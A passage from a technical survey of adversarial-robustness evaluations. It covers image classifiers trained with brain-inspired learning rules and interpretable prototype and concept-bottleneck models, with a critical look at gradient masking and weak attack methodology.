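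Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put a scattering transform, which is fixed and fully understood, in front of a small convolutional network trained by backpropagation. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation budget of 8/255. The network classified 76.4% of clean images correctly, but only 0.04% under PGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack, so the front end gave essentially no protection.

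The title refers to a different version, in which Su and Kempe add random noise to the scattering features. With a moderate amount of noise, this version kept 24.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 9.5% for a front end modelled on the visual cortex of monkeys, but its clean accuracy dropped to 46.1%. Its 39.9% accuracy under AutoAttack overstates its robustness, because PGD fooled the network more often. The gap suggests that the noise was disrupting AutoAttack. A PGD attack that averaged over more samples of the noise might reduce the 24.8% figure as well.

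A small convolutional network with adversarial training still did better. It had 58.1% accuracy on clean images and 31.5% under PGD, compared with 56.3% and 20.7% for the scattering version with less noise. Noise alone doesn't explain the scattering version's result, since the same kind of noise behind the monkey-inspired front end left less than 0.1% accuracy under attack. Combining scattering with noise may have some real effect, but it comes from adding randomness, not from making the network easier to understand.

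There is little or no evidence on how well other feedforward-designed networks resist attacks. PCANet, the closest relative of Kuo's network, also takes its filters from principal components of image patches, but nobody seems to have published an attack on it. ReduNet derives each layer from a formula that spreads the classes apart while compressing each one, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested it with white-box attacks.

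## Tests of networks trained by other learning rules

Kuo and colleagues' feedforward design sets each weight once, from the statistics of the data. Other researchers still train networks over many passes through the data, but replace backpropagation with another rule for updating the weights. Most of them want a rule that a brain could follow. Backpropagation sends the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, and nobody has found a way for neurons to do this. Some also hope that a more brain-like rule will make networks harder to fool, since the changes that fool a network rarely fool people.

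### Feedback alignment

Backpropagation computes an error signal $\delta_l$ for each layer $l$ from the error signal of the layer above it. Feedback alignment changes one term:

$$\text{backpropagation: } \delta_l = \phi'(z_l) \odot W_{l+1}^\top \delta_{l+1} \qquad \text{feedback alignment: } \delta_l = \phi'(z_l) \odot B_{l+1}\, \delta_{l+1}$$

Here $W$ holds the forward weights, $\phi'(z_l)$ is the slope of the layer's non-linear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. $B$ is a fixed random matrix. Random feedback can train a network because the forward weights gradually become similar enough to $B$ for the error signal to be useful.

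Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, trained one LeNet with feedback alignment and another with backpropagation, then attacked both with FGSM, BIM and a version of BIM with momentum. On MNIST, Akrout reported 98% accuracy under attack for feedback alignment and 0.03% for backpropagation, and concluded that feedback alignment provides "actual robustness".

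However, the attacks on the feedback-alignment network used the random matrix $B$ to compute the input gradient, although the trained network's output depends only on the forward weights. Suppose a hidden unit affects the loss through a forward weight of 0.5, but its random feedback weight is −0.3. An attack that uses the feedback weight would try to decrease the unit's output, when increasing that output would raise the loss.

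Akrout cites previous measurements in which the weight updates from feedback alignment were more than 80 degrees from the true gradient in most layers of two ResNets. An error that large would make an attack fail. In the earlier linear classifier example, the correct FGSM step lowered the score by 1.93. A step of the same length at 80 degrees to it would lower the score by only 0.34, and the image would keep its label.

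Akrout raised the budget as far as 1, and the feedback-alignment network's accuracy stayed at about 97%. This is a clear sign that the attack was failing, because an attacker with that budget may replace a 3 with any picture of a 7, and no classifier could stay accurate against that. Adversarial examples computed on the backpropagation network did fool the feedback-alignment network, which proves that such examples existed and that the direct attack had missed them.

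Both networks lost accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but the feedback-alignment network lost it more slowly. Akrout tested perturbation budgets in steps of 0.1, and even the smallest is more than three times the usual 8/255.

A white-box attacker can get the correct gradient by copying the forward weights into an ordinary network with the same layers. The copy produces identical outputs.

### A benchmark of feedback rules

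Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout followed this up in 2021 with BioTorch, a software library that implements feedback alignment and four related learning rules. One of these, direct feedback alignment, sends the output error directly to every layer through random matrices. The other three keep the signs of the forward weights but make their sizes either equal or random. The table gives each rule's error rate on clean images. The range for CIFAR-10 covers two standard optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates.

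| Rule | Weights on the backward pass | CIFAR-10 error, ResNet-20 | ImageNet error, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Forward weights | 8.6–10.0% | 30.4% |
| Uniform sign | Correct signs, equal sizes | 10.1–10.6% | 35.0% |
| Random size, redrawn during training | Correct signs, random sizes | 11.0–11.1% | 37.2% |
| Random size, fixed | Correct signs, random sizes | 11.2% | 36.5% |
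| Feedback alignment | Random | 29.6–32.2% | 85.3% |
| Direct feedback alignment | Random, straight from the output | 32.2–45.9% | 82.5% |

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout then attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM and three versions of PGD, at budgets up to 0.1. The networks trained with fully random feedback lost little accuracy. Among the networks trained with sign-based rules, those with backward weights of random size kept more accuracy than the one with backward weights of equal size. The more the backward weights differed from the forward ones, the more robust the network looked. One would expect this if the attacks followed the training signal instead of the true gradient, and they themselves attribute the differences to noisier gradients.

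One of the PGD versions averages several gradients, a standard way to reduce noise. This can't help here because the feedback matrix is fixed when the attack runs, so the attack averages copies of the same wrong gradient.

None of the alternative rules did better than backpropagation against the Square attack, which uses no gradients. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout ran this test on only 500 images, so it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but probably not one as large as the white-box attacks had suggested. All the alternative rules except direct feedback alignment resisted a second gradient-free attack better than backpropagation did, but that attack changes at most five pixels, so the result is weak evidence about robustness at the usual perturbation budgets.

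Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025), in *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, used the sign-based rules only to fine-tune networks. They took AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 models pretrained on ImageNet with backpropagation and fine-tuned all the weights. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, which removes the main weakness of feedback alignment. They report better robustness to FGSM and five-step PGD, and attribute it to the rule not depending on exact gradients.

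Berriche and colleagues also included two attacks that use only the network's predicted labels, HopSkipJump and the similar Boundary Attack, to show that the fine-tuned networks remain as vulnerable to gradient-free attacks as ordinary ones. They treat the contrast with gradient-based attacks as evidence of what the sign-based rule does. In Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's terms, the contrast is a symptom of gradient masking, and an attacker who used the real forward weights should remove the fine-tuned networks' advantage.

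### Hebbian learning

A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. It needs no error signal from later layers. Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, used such a rule to train a layer of 2,000 neurons without labels. For an image $x$, scaled to length 1, neuron $k$ computes its similarity to the image and competes with the other neurons through a softmax. It then updates its weights $w_k$:

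$$u_k = w_k^\top x, \qquad y_k = \frac{e^{u_k + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j + b_j}}, \qquad \Delta w_k = \eta\, y_k\,(x - u_k w_k)$$

The bias $b_k$ follows a similar rule and records how often the neuron wins. For example, if an image has two pixels, (0.6, 0.8), and a neuron has weights (1, 0), their similarity is 0.6. If $y_k$ is 0.9 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, the weights change by 0.09 × (0, 0.8) and become (1, 0.072), which points slightly more towards the image. Over many images, each neuron learns the average of a group of similar images, such as sevens with a crossbar. A linear classifier trained with labels then predicts the digit from the 2,000 outputs.

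Unlike the feedback-alignment studies, Moraitis and colleagues appear to have attacked the function that their network, SoftHebb, actually computes. They used white-box PGD with 200 steps and five restarts, after checking how the number and size of the steps affected the result. On MNIST, a network of the same size trained by backpropagation fell to about 50% accuracy at a budget of 16/255. SoftHebb fell that far only at about 64/255, where the backpropagation network's accuracy was down to zero. Clean accuracy can't explain the gap, since the two networks scored 97.8% and 98.65%.

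On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, SoftHebb also resisted attacks better than the network trained by backpropagation. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, 87.5% against 90.6%, but very small adversarial changes were enough to reduce the backpropagation network's accuracy below SoftHebb's.

The softmax seems unlikely to have hidden the gradient as it did in defensive distillation. The MNIST experiments used a softmax with base 1,000 instead of $e$, so even if one neuron matched the image perfectly and another not at all, their outputs would differ only by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring biases. In the distilled network, the factor was around $10^{217}$.

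Moraitis and colleagues also tested whether any method that learns without labels would be as robust. They compared a 100-neuron SoftHebb with k-means clustering and principal component analysis, each followed by a trained classifier, and found SoftHebb the most robust to both noise and PGD. On clean digits, SoftHebb scored 91.1%, k-means 90.6% and principal component analysis 82.7%. However, SoftHebb used a softmax, while the other two used ReLU because they scored only 53.6% and 28.6% with a softmax. In another control, a backpropagation network with a softmax in its hidden layer was also less robust than SoftHebb, but its clean accuracy was only 94.4% on MNIST and 75.9% on Fashion-MNIST. Neither the softmax nor unsupervised learning explains the result by itself. The two together still might, because the controls don't include k-means with a well-tuned softmax, which would be the closest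 comparison.

To make SoftHebb misread a 4 as a 0, PGD had to change the image until a person would also start to read it as a 0. This makes sense if the neurons store average digits, because the most effective way to raise the match with an average 0 is to add the strokes of a 0.

SoftHebb's robustness may not extend to photographs, because digits form fairly tight groups in pixel space. An average 7 still looks like a 7, whereas an average cat is a blur. SoftHebb scored only 50.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, and Moraitis and colleagues tested its robustness only on the two simpler datasets. Even on MNIST, it is far less robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which kept 89% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, larger than 64/255 (about 0.25). PGD was the only attack Moraitis and colleagues ran, so a query attack such as Square would be an easy further check.

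The evidence for a newer rule of this family is similar. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) reports that accuracy under PGD stays stable up to a perturbation budget of 0.1 and then declines steadily, while accuracy with a competing brain-inspired rule drops sharply. The comparison uses FGSM and PGD, which both depend on the gradient.

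### Predictive coding

In a predictive coding network, each layer tries to predict the activity of the layer below it, which is nearer the image. In simplified form, layer $i$ has activity $v_i$ and error $e_i$, and the weights $M_i$ change according to

$$e_i = v_i - M_i\, \sigma(v_{i+1}) - b_i, \qquad \Delta M_i \propto e_i\, \sigma(v_{i+1})^\top,$$

where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. If the layer above predicts 0.5 and the unit's activity is 0.8, the error is 0.3, and the weight rises in proportion to 0.3 times the activity that made the prediction. During training, the program fixes the image at one end and the label at the other, lets the activities settle so that the errors shrink, and then updates the weights. Every quantity in the update is available at the connection itself.

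Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, used a predictive coding network to clean attacked images before an ordinary classifier labelled them. They held the pixels fixed while the network settled, then released them so that the image could drift towards one the network predicted better. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on a small convolutional classifier, for images that the predictive coding network could itself classify.

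| Dataset and attack | Misclassified before cleaning | Misclassified after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 74.0% | 11.6% |
| MNIST, average of FGSM, BIM and PGD | 22.4% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 99.96% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, average of FGSM, BIM and PGD | 76.1% | 53.2% |

Ganjidoost and Orchard computed all the attacks on the classifier alone, so none was adaptive. As with Saak filtering, the cleaning worked much better against Carlini-Wagner changes than against FGSM and its relatives. They describe their method as ineffective against those three attacks. The budget for the three is unclear, because the paper gives it as 0.75, but a change that large on a scale from 0 to 1 should fool an undefended digit classifier far more than 22% of the time.

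The results also depend on which images are used. The predictive coding network correctly classified only 74% of MNIST digits and 23% of CIFAR-10 images, so the CIFAR-10 results in the table come from less than a quarter of the dataset. On MNIST digits the network had misclassified, cleaning barely changed the average for FGSM, BIM and PGD (37.1% before and 37.2% after).

An adaptive attacker could compute gradients through the settling process or use a differentiable stand-in for it, as Athalye and colleagues did with PixelDefend.

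*Predify* (2021) tested predictive coding more convincingly, and the benefit appears much smaller. It adds feedback connections to EfficientNet-B0, a standard convolutional network, so that the network revises its activity over several time steps. With more time steps, an attacker had to change the image slightly more to fool the network. The attacks included BIM, a version of PGD, and HopSkipJump. Misleading gradients can't stop HopSkipJump because it needs only the network's predicted label, but it was run on only 100 images.

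### Oscillatory predictive learning

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report a far larger effect in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. They make biologically motivated changes to the architecture and training task, but their network still learns its weights by backpropagation, so it doesn't test another learning rule.

The units are oscillators. Each one is a vector of length 1 which, with two dimensions, amounts to the hand of a clock. At every step, unit $k$ turns under the influence of the image ($c_k$) and of neighbouring units:

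$$x_k \leftarrow \frac{x_k + \gamma\, \Delta x_k}{\|x_k + \gamma\, \Delta x_k\|}, \qquad \Delta x_k = \Omega_k x_k + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_k}\Big(c_k + \sum_j J_{kj}\, x_j\Big)$$

$\Omega_k$ gives the unit its own rotation, $J$ holds the learned connections, and the projection keeps only the part of the pull at right angles to the unit. If a unit points along (1, 0), has no rotation of its own and is subject to a pull of (0.3, 0.4), the projection keeps only the 0.4. With $\gamma = 1$, the unit turns by about 22 degrees. When an attack disturbs some units, their neighbours are meant to pull them back into alignment.

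The network first learns, without labels, to predict its own representation of one altered view of an image from another altered view of the same image. It then learns to classify images. Habibi and colleagues used no adversarial examples in either stage and no images beyond the training set.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report these results for a network with 86.8% clean accuracy:

| Attack | Accuracy |
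|---|---|
| AutoAttack's version for randomised models, averaging 20 gradients | 76.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps, five restarts, averaging 5 gradients | 76.1% |
| Square | 81.8% |
| PGD examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.6% |

If the first figure is right, this network beats the best adversarially trained one, which reaches about 75%, and used less than a hundredth of the RobustBench leader's training computation. Adversarial training without extra images has reached only about 58%.

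Several checks support the result. The attackers averaged over the oscillators' random starting positions, and a version with no randomness scored about the same (76.8%), so random noise doesn't explain the network's robustness. The black-box Square attack was less effective than the white-box attacks, as expected when gradients are reliable.

The transfer attack reduced accuracy by 6 points more than the white-box attacks did, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might lower the score. Robust accuracy is at most 70.6%, and lower still if the white-box attacks fool some images that the transferred ones don't. The transfer attack was also stronger under the l2 norm at a budget of 0.5, where accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 82.1% under PGD.

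Increasing the number of oscillator dimensions from two to four raises clean accuracy to 92.1% but cuts accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that units with only two dimensions have to move together and so can't follow an attack individually. Another possibility is that the two-dimensional network's gradients are masked, which makes gradient-based attacks less effective. Testing that network on adversarial examples computed on the four-dimensional one, where gradients clearly work, could help distinguish the two explanations. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used much the same method on "Ensemble everything everywhere".

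Habibi and colleagues tailored their attacks to the network's randomness, but they report no attack designed around its oscillators. Until someone tries one, 70.6% is an upper bound on the network's robustness, and the true figure could be much lower. An ordinary ResNet-50 given the same predictive pretraining kept 0.17% accuracy under attack, so the pretraining alone gives no protection.

### The Forward-Forward algorithm

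Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. Adamson (2025), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, describes the usual version for MNIST. The program writes a label into the black border of each digit by changing one of the first ten pixels. An image with its correct label is a positive sample, and the same image with a wrong label is a negative one. Each layer computes

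$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_j a_j^2 - \theta)}}$$

from its activities $a_j$ and a threshold $\theta$, and adjusts its own weights to raise $p$ for positive samples and lower it for negative ones. With activities of 1 and 2 and a threshold of 4, the sum of squares is 5 and $p$ is 0.73.

There seems to be no published adversarial attack on a network trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm. Adamson studied how quickly the layers learn and how their accuracy relates to that of the whole network. *The Integrated Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which combines the method with shallow backpropagation, claims better robustness to noisy training data. With 75% of the MNIST training data corrupted by several kinds of noise, the combined method had an error rate of about 5.5%, lower than backpropagation's. A network that copes with noisy training data can still fail against changes computed for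 a particular test image.

Activation learning is the most closely related method with a claim about adversarial attacks. It is a local learning rule that also scores an image by the sum of the network's squared outputs. Zhou (2022), in *Activation Learning by Local Competitions*, calls it "reasonably more resistant to adversarial attacks", based on small datasets.

A Forward-Forward network should be straightforward to attack. The derivative of the sum of squares with respect to each activity $a_j$ is $2a_j$, and an attacker can backpropagate it to the pixels even though training never does. The attacker would need to leave the label pixels unchanged, since altering them would amount to supplying the answer.

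### Clean accuracy and small datasets

Many of these rules work well only on easy data. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) compared a range of them and found that feedback alignment and predictive coding were competitive with backpropagation on MNIST but often fell well short of it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Hebbian learning did much worse than the other rules.

Low clean accuracy can make the drop under attack look small, as it did for the Saak classifier, but it doesn't protect a network. Both of Kuo and colleagues' networks had low accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and direct attacks still reduced it to near chance. Low clean accuracy therefore doesn't explain why feedback alignment's accuracy stayed nearly flat under PGD, but the attack's use of the wrong gradient can.

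SoftHebb's robustness gain is the best supported of those from a different learning rule, because it appeared under a long attack on the network's real function and at nearly equal clean accuracy. The evidence is limited by the data, since nobody has shown a comparable gain on colour photographs for a network trained without backpropagation, under both an attack that uses correct gradients and a query attack.

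## Attacks on classifiers designed to be interpretable

Most classifiers designed to be interpretable still learn their weights by backpropagation, so an attacker can compute input gradients through them as easily as through an ordinary network. They also give an explanation with each label, and an attacker can target either or both. For example, a skin-lesion classifier might answer "benign" and highlight the parts of the image that support this answer. An attacker could change the answer to "malignant", or leave the answer alone and make the classifier highlight irrelevant skin. The most dangerous attack would change the answer but keep the explanation plausible, so that a doctor who checked it would find nothing wrong. A classifier can resist one of these attacks and fail against another, and most published tests cover only one.

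### PrototypeDL: the right digit for the wrong reasons

PrototypeDL is an early prototype classifier for handwritten digits. It encodes an image as a list of numbers, measures the distance from that list to each of 15 learned prototypes, and computes each class score as a weighted sum of those distances. Each prototype has a picture, so a person can see that an image labelled "2" lies close to a typical 2.

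Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked this explanation and tried to keep the label unchanged. They used PGD to find an altered image $x'$ that maximises, apart from a small extra term,

$$D(x', y) - \lambda R(x', y) - \xi L(x', y).$$

$D$ is the average distance to the prototypes of the correct digit $y$, $R$ is the average distance to all the other prototypes, and $L$ is the classification loss. The attack therefore pushes the image away from the correct digit's prototypes and towards the others, with a penalty for changing the predicted digit.

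The attack worked well on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. One handwritten 2 was originally at distances of 0.23 and 0.34 from the two prototypes of a 2. After the attack, these distances were 1.29 and 1.12, and the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94. The network still classified the image as a 2, which is possible because its last layer weighs all 15 distances instead of picking the nearest prototype. Across the test set, the altered digits were about as close to the prototypes of some wrong digit as to those of the right one.

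Zheng and colleagues also attacked a self-explaining neural network, which describes an image by 12 learned concepts and multiplies each by a coefficient. Its designers tried to make explanations stable by limiting how fast the coefficients can change when the concepts change. This condition does not limit how the concepts change when the image changes. The attack left the coefficients mostly alone and changed the concepts, so that a 9 got nearly the concept values of a 2. PrototypeDL's explanations failed too, although it meets the stability condition perfectly because its coefficients never change.

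The perturbation budget is large, but Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network withstood most attacks at the same budget, so this attack isn't bound to succeed just because the images are small.

### ProtoPNet and the head on the stomach

ProtoPNet compares parts of photographs instead of whole images. A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, each describing one region. The next layer compares every region $z$ with every prototype $p$:

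$$s(z, p) = \log\frac{\|z - p\|_2 + 1}{\|z - p\|_2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, not a perturbation budget. A distance of 0.01 gives a score of about 4.6, and a distance of 1 gives about 0.7. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest score anywhere in the image, and the last layer turns these scores into a label.

Late in training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest region from a training photograph of the same class. The network can then show its evidence as pairs of image regions, such as the head of the bird being classified next to the head of a training bird. The usual test uses ten prototypes per species on CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

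Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, pointed out that matching a prototype to an image region means something to a person only if regions with similar vectors also look alike. They tested this with 40 steps of PGD and a maximum perturbation of 8/255. The attack raised a prototype's similarity to a region they had chosen and lowered its similarity to the region it had originally matched. In one example, the prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach after the attack, with a higher similarity score than it had originally had with the head. The network still labelled the altered images correctly.

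They also ran an ordinary attack on the label, and repeated both attacks on networks with adversarial training:

| Backbone and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 | Photographs with a misplaced prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

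The last column covers 200 correctly classified photographs. The attack counted as a success if it moved any of the five best-matching prototypes to a different place.

Most importantly, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell to zero at the standard attack budget, so its design protected its labels no better than an undefended ordinary network would. Adversarial training made both the labels and the explanations more robust, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points and left roughly three in ten explanations open to attack. These figures may still overstate robustness, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained against single-step attacks and measured accuracy with only ten steps of PGD.

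Explanations can also mislead without an attacker. In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species with low-quality JPEG. The ResNet-18 version scored 80.2% on test photographs with the same species compressed, but 44.8% on the originals. It had evidently learned to use compression marks to identify species, but the displayed prototypes showed only bird parts. Compressing random training images from every species largely fixed the problem.

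### Recognising birds by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, let the attacker change the model itself. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype classifier built on a vision transformer, to classify bird species. They then replaced each prototype's bird part with the part that had the most similar vector in a set of car photographs, and retrained the last layer to correct for the small differences between the vectors.

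With car prototypes instead of bird prototypes, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% in the best version, from 86.1% to 83.6% in the largest, and from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest. In the largest version, the strongest evidence for one seabird was the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4.

This attack shows that a prototype network's accuracy is weak evidence that its prototypes make sense, because the network classifies images using the prototype vectors, and the pictures are only labels attached to them. The attack doesn't make the classifier mislabel any particular image. The mismatch is obvious with cars, but a person might not notice it with slightly wrong bird parts or medical images. Baniecki and Biecek attribute this to confirmation bias, since people who expect two patches to look alike tend to find a resemblance.

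### Adversarially trained prototypes

Prototypes might help adversarial training even if they don't make a network robust by themselves. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues tested this in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025). Their network has one prototype vector per class, which also serves as that class's weights in the last layer. The loss pulls each image's features towards the prototype of its class, pushes neighbouring prototypes apart and, as in TRADES, penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Attacked images can change only the layers below the prototypes, so only clean images can move the prototypes themselves.

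The comparison used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same training schedule for every method:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.39% | 0.00% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% |
| Adversarially trained prototypes | 84.63% | 49.18% |

The prototypes added 0.18 points of robust accuracy over TRADES, which is less than the sampling error for 10,000 test images. The gain of about three points in clean accuracy is more convincing. On CIFAR-100, the method had the highest clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks (59.77%), but another form of adversarial training was slightly more robust (25.73% versus 25.39%).

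Adversarial training therefore accounts for nearly all the robustness. The result is also below the 52.48% that RobustBench lists for a network of the same size trained without extra images. It is weak evidence about interpretability, because each prototype is a vector with no corresponding image. Much simpler nearest-prototype classifiers can be certified as robust, but this requires a distance with known mathematical properties, which distances between a deep network's features usually lack.

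### Attacks on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, $c = g(x)$, and then predicts the label from that list alone, $y = f(c)$. A person can read the list and correct a wrong entry, such as "black wing", to see how the label changes.

An attacker can also target the list itself. People may act on its entries directly, as when a doctor treats a bone spur listed in the model's output for an X-ray. Every label depends on this short list of numbers, often through a single linear layer, so an attacker can calculate exactly which entries to change.

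In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022), Sinha, Huai and colleagues studied attacks that change the concepts a model predicts but keep its label. One attack erases concepts by pushing their scores below the threshold for being present, another introduces concepts that weren't there, and a third does both. The researchers tested 500 images from each of three datasets: digits with 12 concepts, birds with 112, and knee X-rays with 10. They skipped images that the model had mislabelled or whose concepts it had predicted badly. The table shows how often the researchers could erase a concept.

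| Model | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages trained together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts trained first, then labels | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Adversarial training on concepts | 18% | 23% | 1% |

For the X-rays, whose concepts are measurements on a scale, "erased" means that the value changed by more than a set amount.

The introduction attack on birds kept 92% of the original concepts and added new ones equal to about a third of the original list. The combined attack was more destructive, and only 20% of the concepts listed for a bird before or after it were listed both times. An ordinary adversarial attack that ignored the concept scores erased at most 4% of concepts, so a test with standard attacks would have missed almost all of the problem.

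Sinha and colleagues argue that training both stages together makes concepts easier to attack, because the first stage can learn patterns that help predict the label but have little to do with the concept. The erasure results fit this explanation, but the combined attack on X-rays contradicts it, moving the average concept value by 1.06 in the model trained in sequence and by 0.57 in the one trained jointly.

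Their defence trains the model to predict the right concepts even when an image has been altered to disrupt them. With this training, 54% of a bird's concepts survived the combined attack by the same measure, compared with 20% without it. The improvement came from adversarial training, as it did for the repaired ProtoPNet, and not from the concept layer.

### Correcting a wrong attribute

Instead of keeping every concept correct, a model could be built to tolerate a few wrong ones. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, tried this with a kind of concept bottleneck model. A neural network first gives probabilities for attributes such as colour and shape. A probabilistic circuit, which stores how often each class occurs with each combination of attributes, then converts these into class probabilities:

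$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(y \mid a) \prod_{k} P(a_k \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every combination $a$ of attribute values. Chen and Zhao prove that an attack can't change the class probabilities by more than it changes the attribute probabilities, so the circuit never amplifies an attack, whereas a linear layer with large weights can. This bound doesn't help if the attribute network is easy to fool, as it usually is.

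The improved version borrows the idea behind error-correcting codes. Suppose a no-entry sign is red and circular with a slash, and an attack makes the first stage output "blue". The original circuit gives "no entry" little support because the combination is now a blue circle with a slash. The improved version adds up the probability of every combination close to a known sign, so a blue circle with a slash still counts towards "no entry". If any two classes differ in at least $d$ attributes, the model can tolerate $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong attributes, for example one when $d = 3$.

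In one test, each image contained five handwritten digits and the task was to predict their sum. Chen and Zhao allowed only digit combinations that made any two classes differ in all five digits. When an attack with a budget of 0.11 targeted one digit, the original circuit's accuracy fell below 40%, while the improved version's stayed above 80%. When the attack targeted two digits, the improved version still led the best alternative by 37 points. Its lead tended to shrink when the attack targeted more than two, as the formula predicts.

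The advantage faded on traffic signs as the attack budget grew. The attribute network had learned to associate certain colours with certain shapes, so an attack on one attribute also degraded its predictions of the others. Adversarial training of the attribute network reduced this effect and made both versions more robust.

The digit result depends on how the data were arranged. Real classes often differ in a single attribute, and an error in that attribute then cannot be corrected. The attacks also targeted chosen attributes rather than the final label, so an attacker who followed the gradient of the class score through both stages might do better. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, which gives some reason for caution.

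Stability alone is a poor goal. When Chen and Zhao set the improved model to tolerate five wrong digits out of five, attacks had no effect because the model no longer used the image. It scored 29.9% on both clean and attacked images.

### Distance in concept space

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measured how far an attacker must move the concept scores to change a label. If the second stage is linear, DeepFool's formula gives this distance, with concept scores in place of pixels. It is the current class's score minus the target class's score, divided by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors.

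Sridhar trained a model on 15 bird species with 312 concepts. The average change needed was 0.46. The proposed defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the loss that rewards the model for making this distance larger:

| Strength of SPECTRA | Clean accuracy | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36.8 million |

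The abstract reports an increase in distance to over 4,200 and an accuracy loss of no more than 2.2%, but these figures come from different settings. When the distance reaches 4,250, the model has lost 10.6 points of accuracy. The setting with a loss of only 2 points raises the distance to 14.30.

The larger distances are also weak evidence of robustness. Every concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores can differ by at most √312, or about 17.7. If the table's figures are distances of this kind, a required change in the thousands means that no possible list of concept scores would change the label. A second stage that ignored the concepts would score just as well. The formula can produce distances above the maximum because its result grows without limit as the two classes' weights become equal.

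A real attacker changes pixels, and Sridhar's link between pixels and concepts is weak. If the first stage never changes the concepts by more than $L$ times the change in the image, then moving the concepts by $\delta$ requires a pixel change of at least $\|\delta\|_2 / L$. With $L = 1{,}000$, a concept distance of 14.30 guarantees only that the pixel change is at least 0.014, and SPECTRA does nothing to keep $L$ small. The only evidence from attacked images is two examples in which an ordinary model's label changed and the defended model's didn't. Running the same PGD attack at 8/255 on both models would be much more informative.

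### Why studies of concept models disagree

In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) found concept bottleneck models more robust than standard convolutional networks, especially when the two stages were trained in sequence. Their conclusion was more favourable than that of Sinha and colleagues.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disagreement mainly to what each study measured. Rasheed and colleagues checked whether the final label stayed the same under weak to moderate attacks, whereas Sinha and colleagues checked whether attacks could change the concepts without changing the label. A model can pass the first test and fail the second because many different lists of concepts lead to the same label. The two studies mostly agree on training, since both found an advantage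 in learning the concepts first.

Zhang and colleagues compared the kinds of robustness directly, using an ordinary classifier and a concept bottleneck model with the same ResNet-50 backbone. They tested both on pictures from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. They made what they call geometric perturbations by adding noise to that list, and semantic ones by switching named concepts inside the generator, such as a wing colour. The table shows how often each classifier's label changed on generated birds.

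| Random change | Ordinary classifier | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Geometric, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| One concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Five concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Ten concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% |

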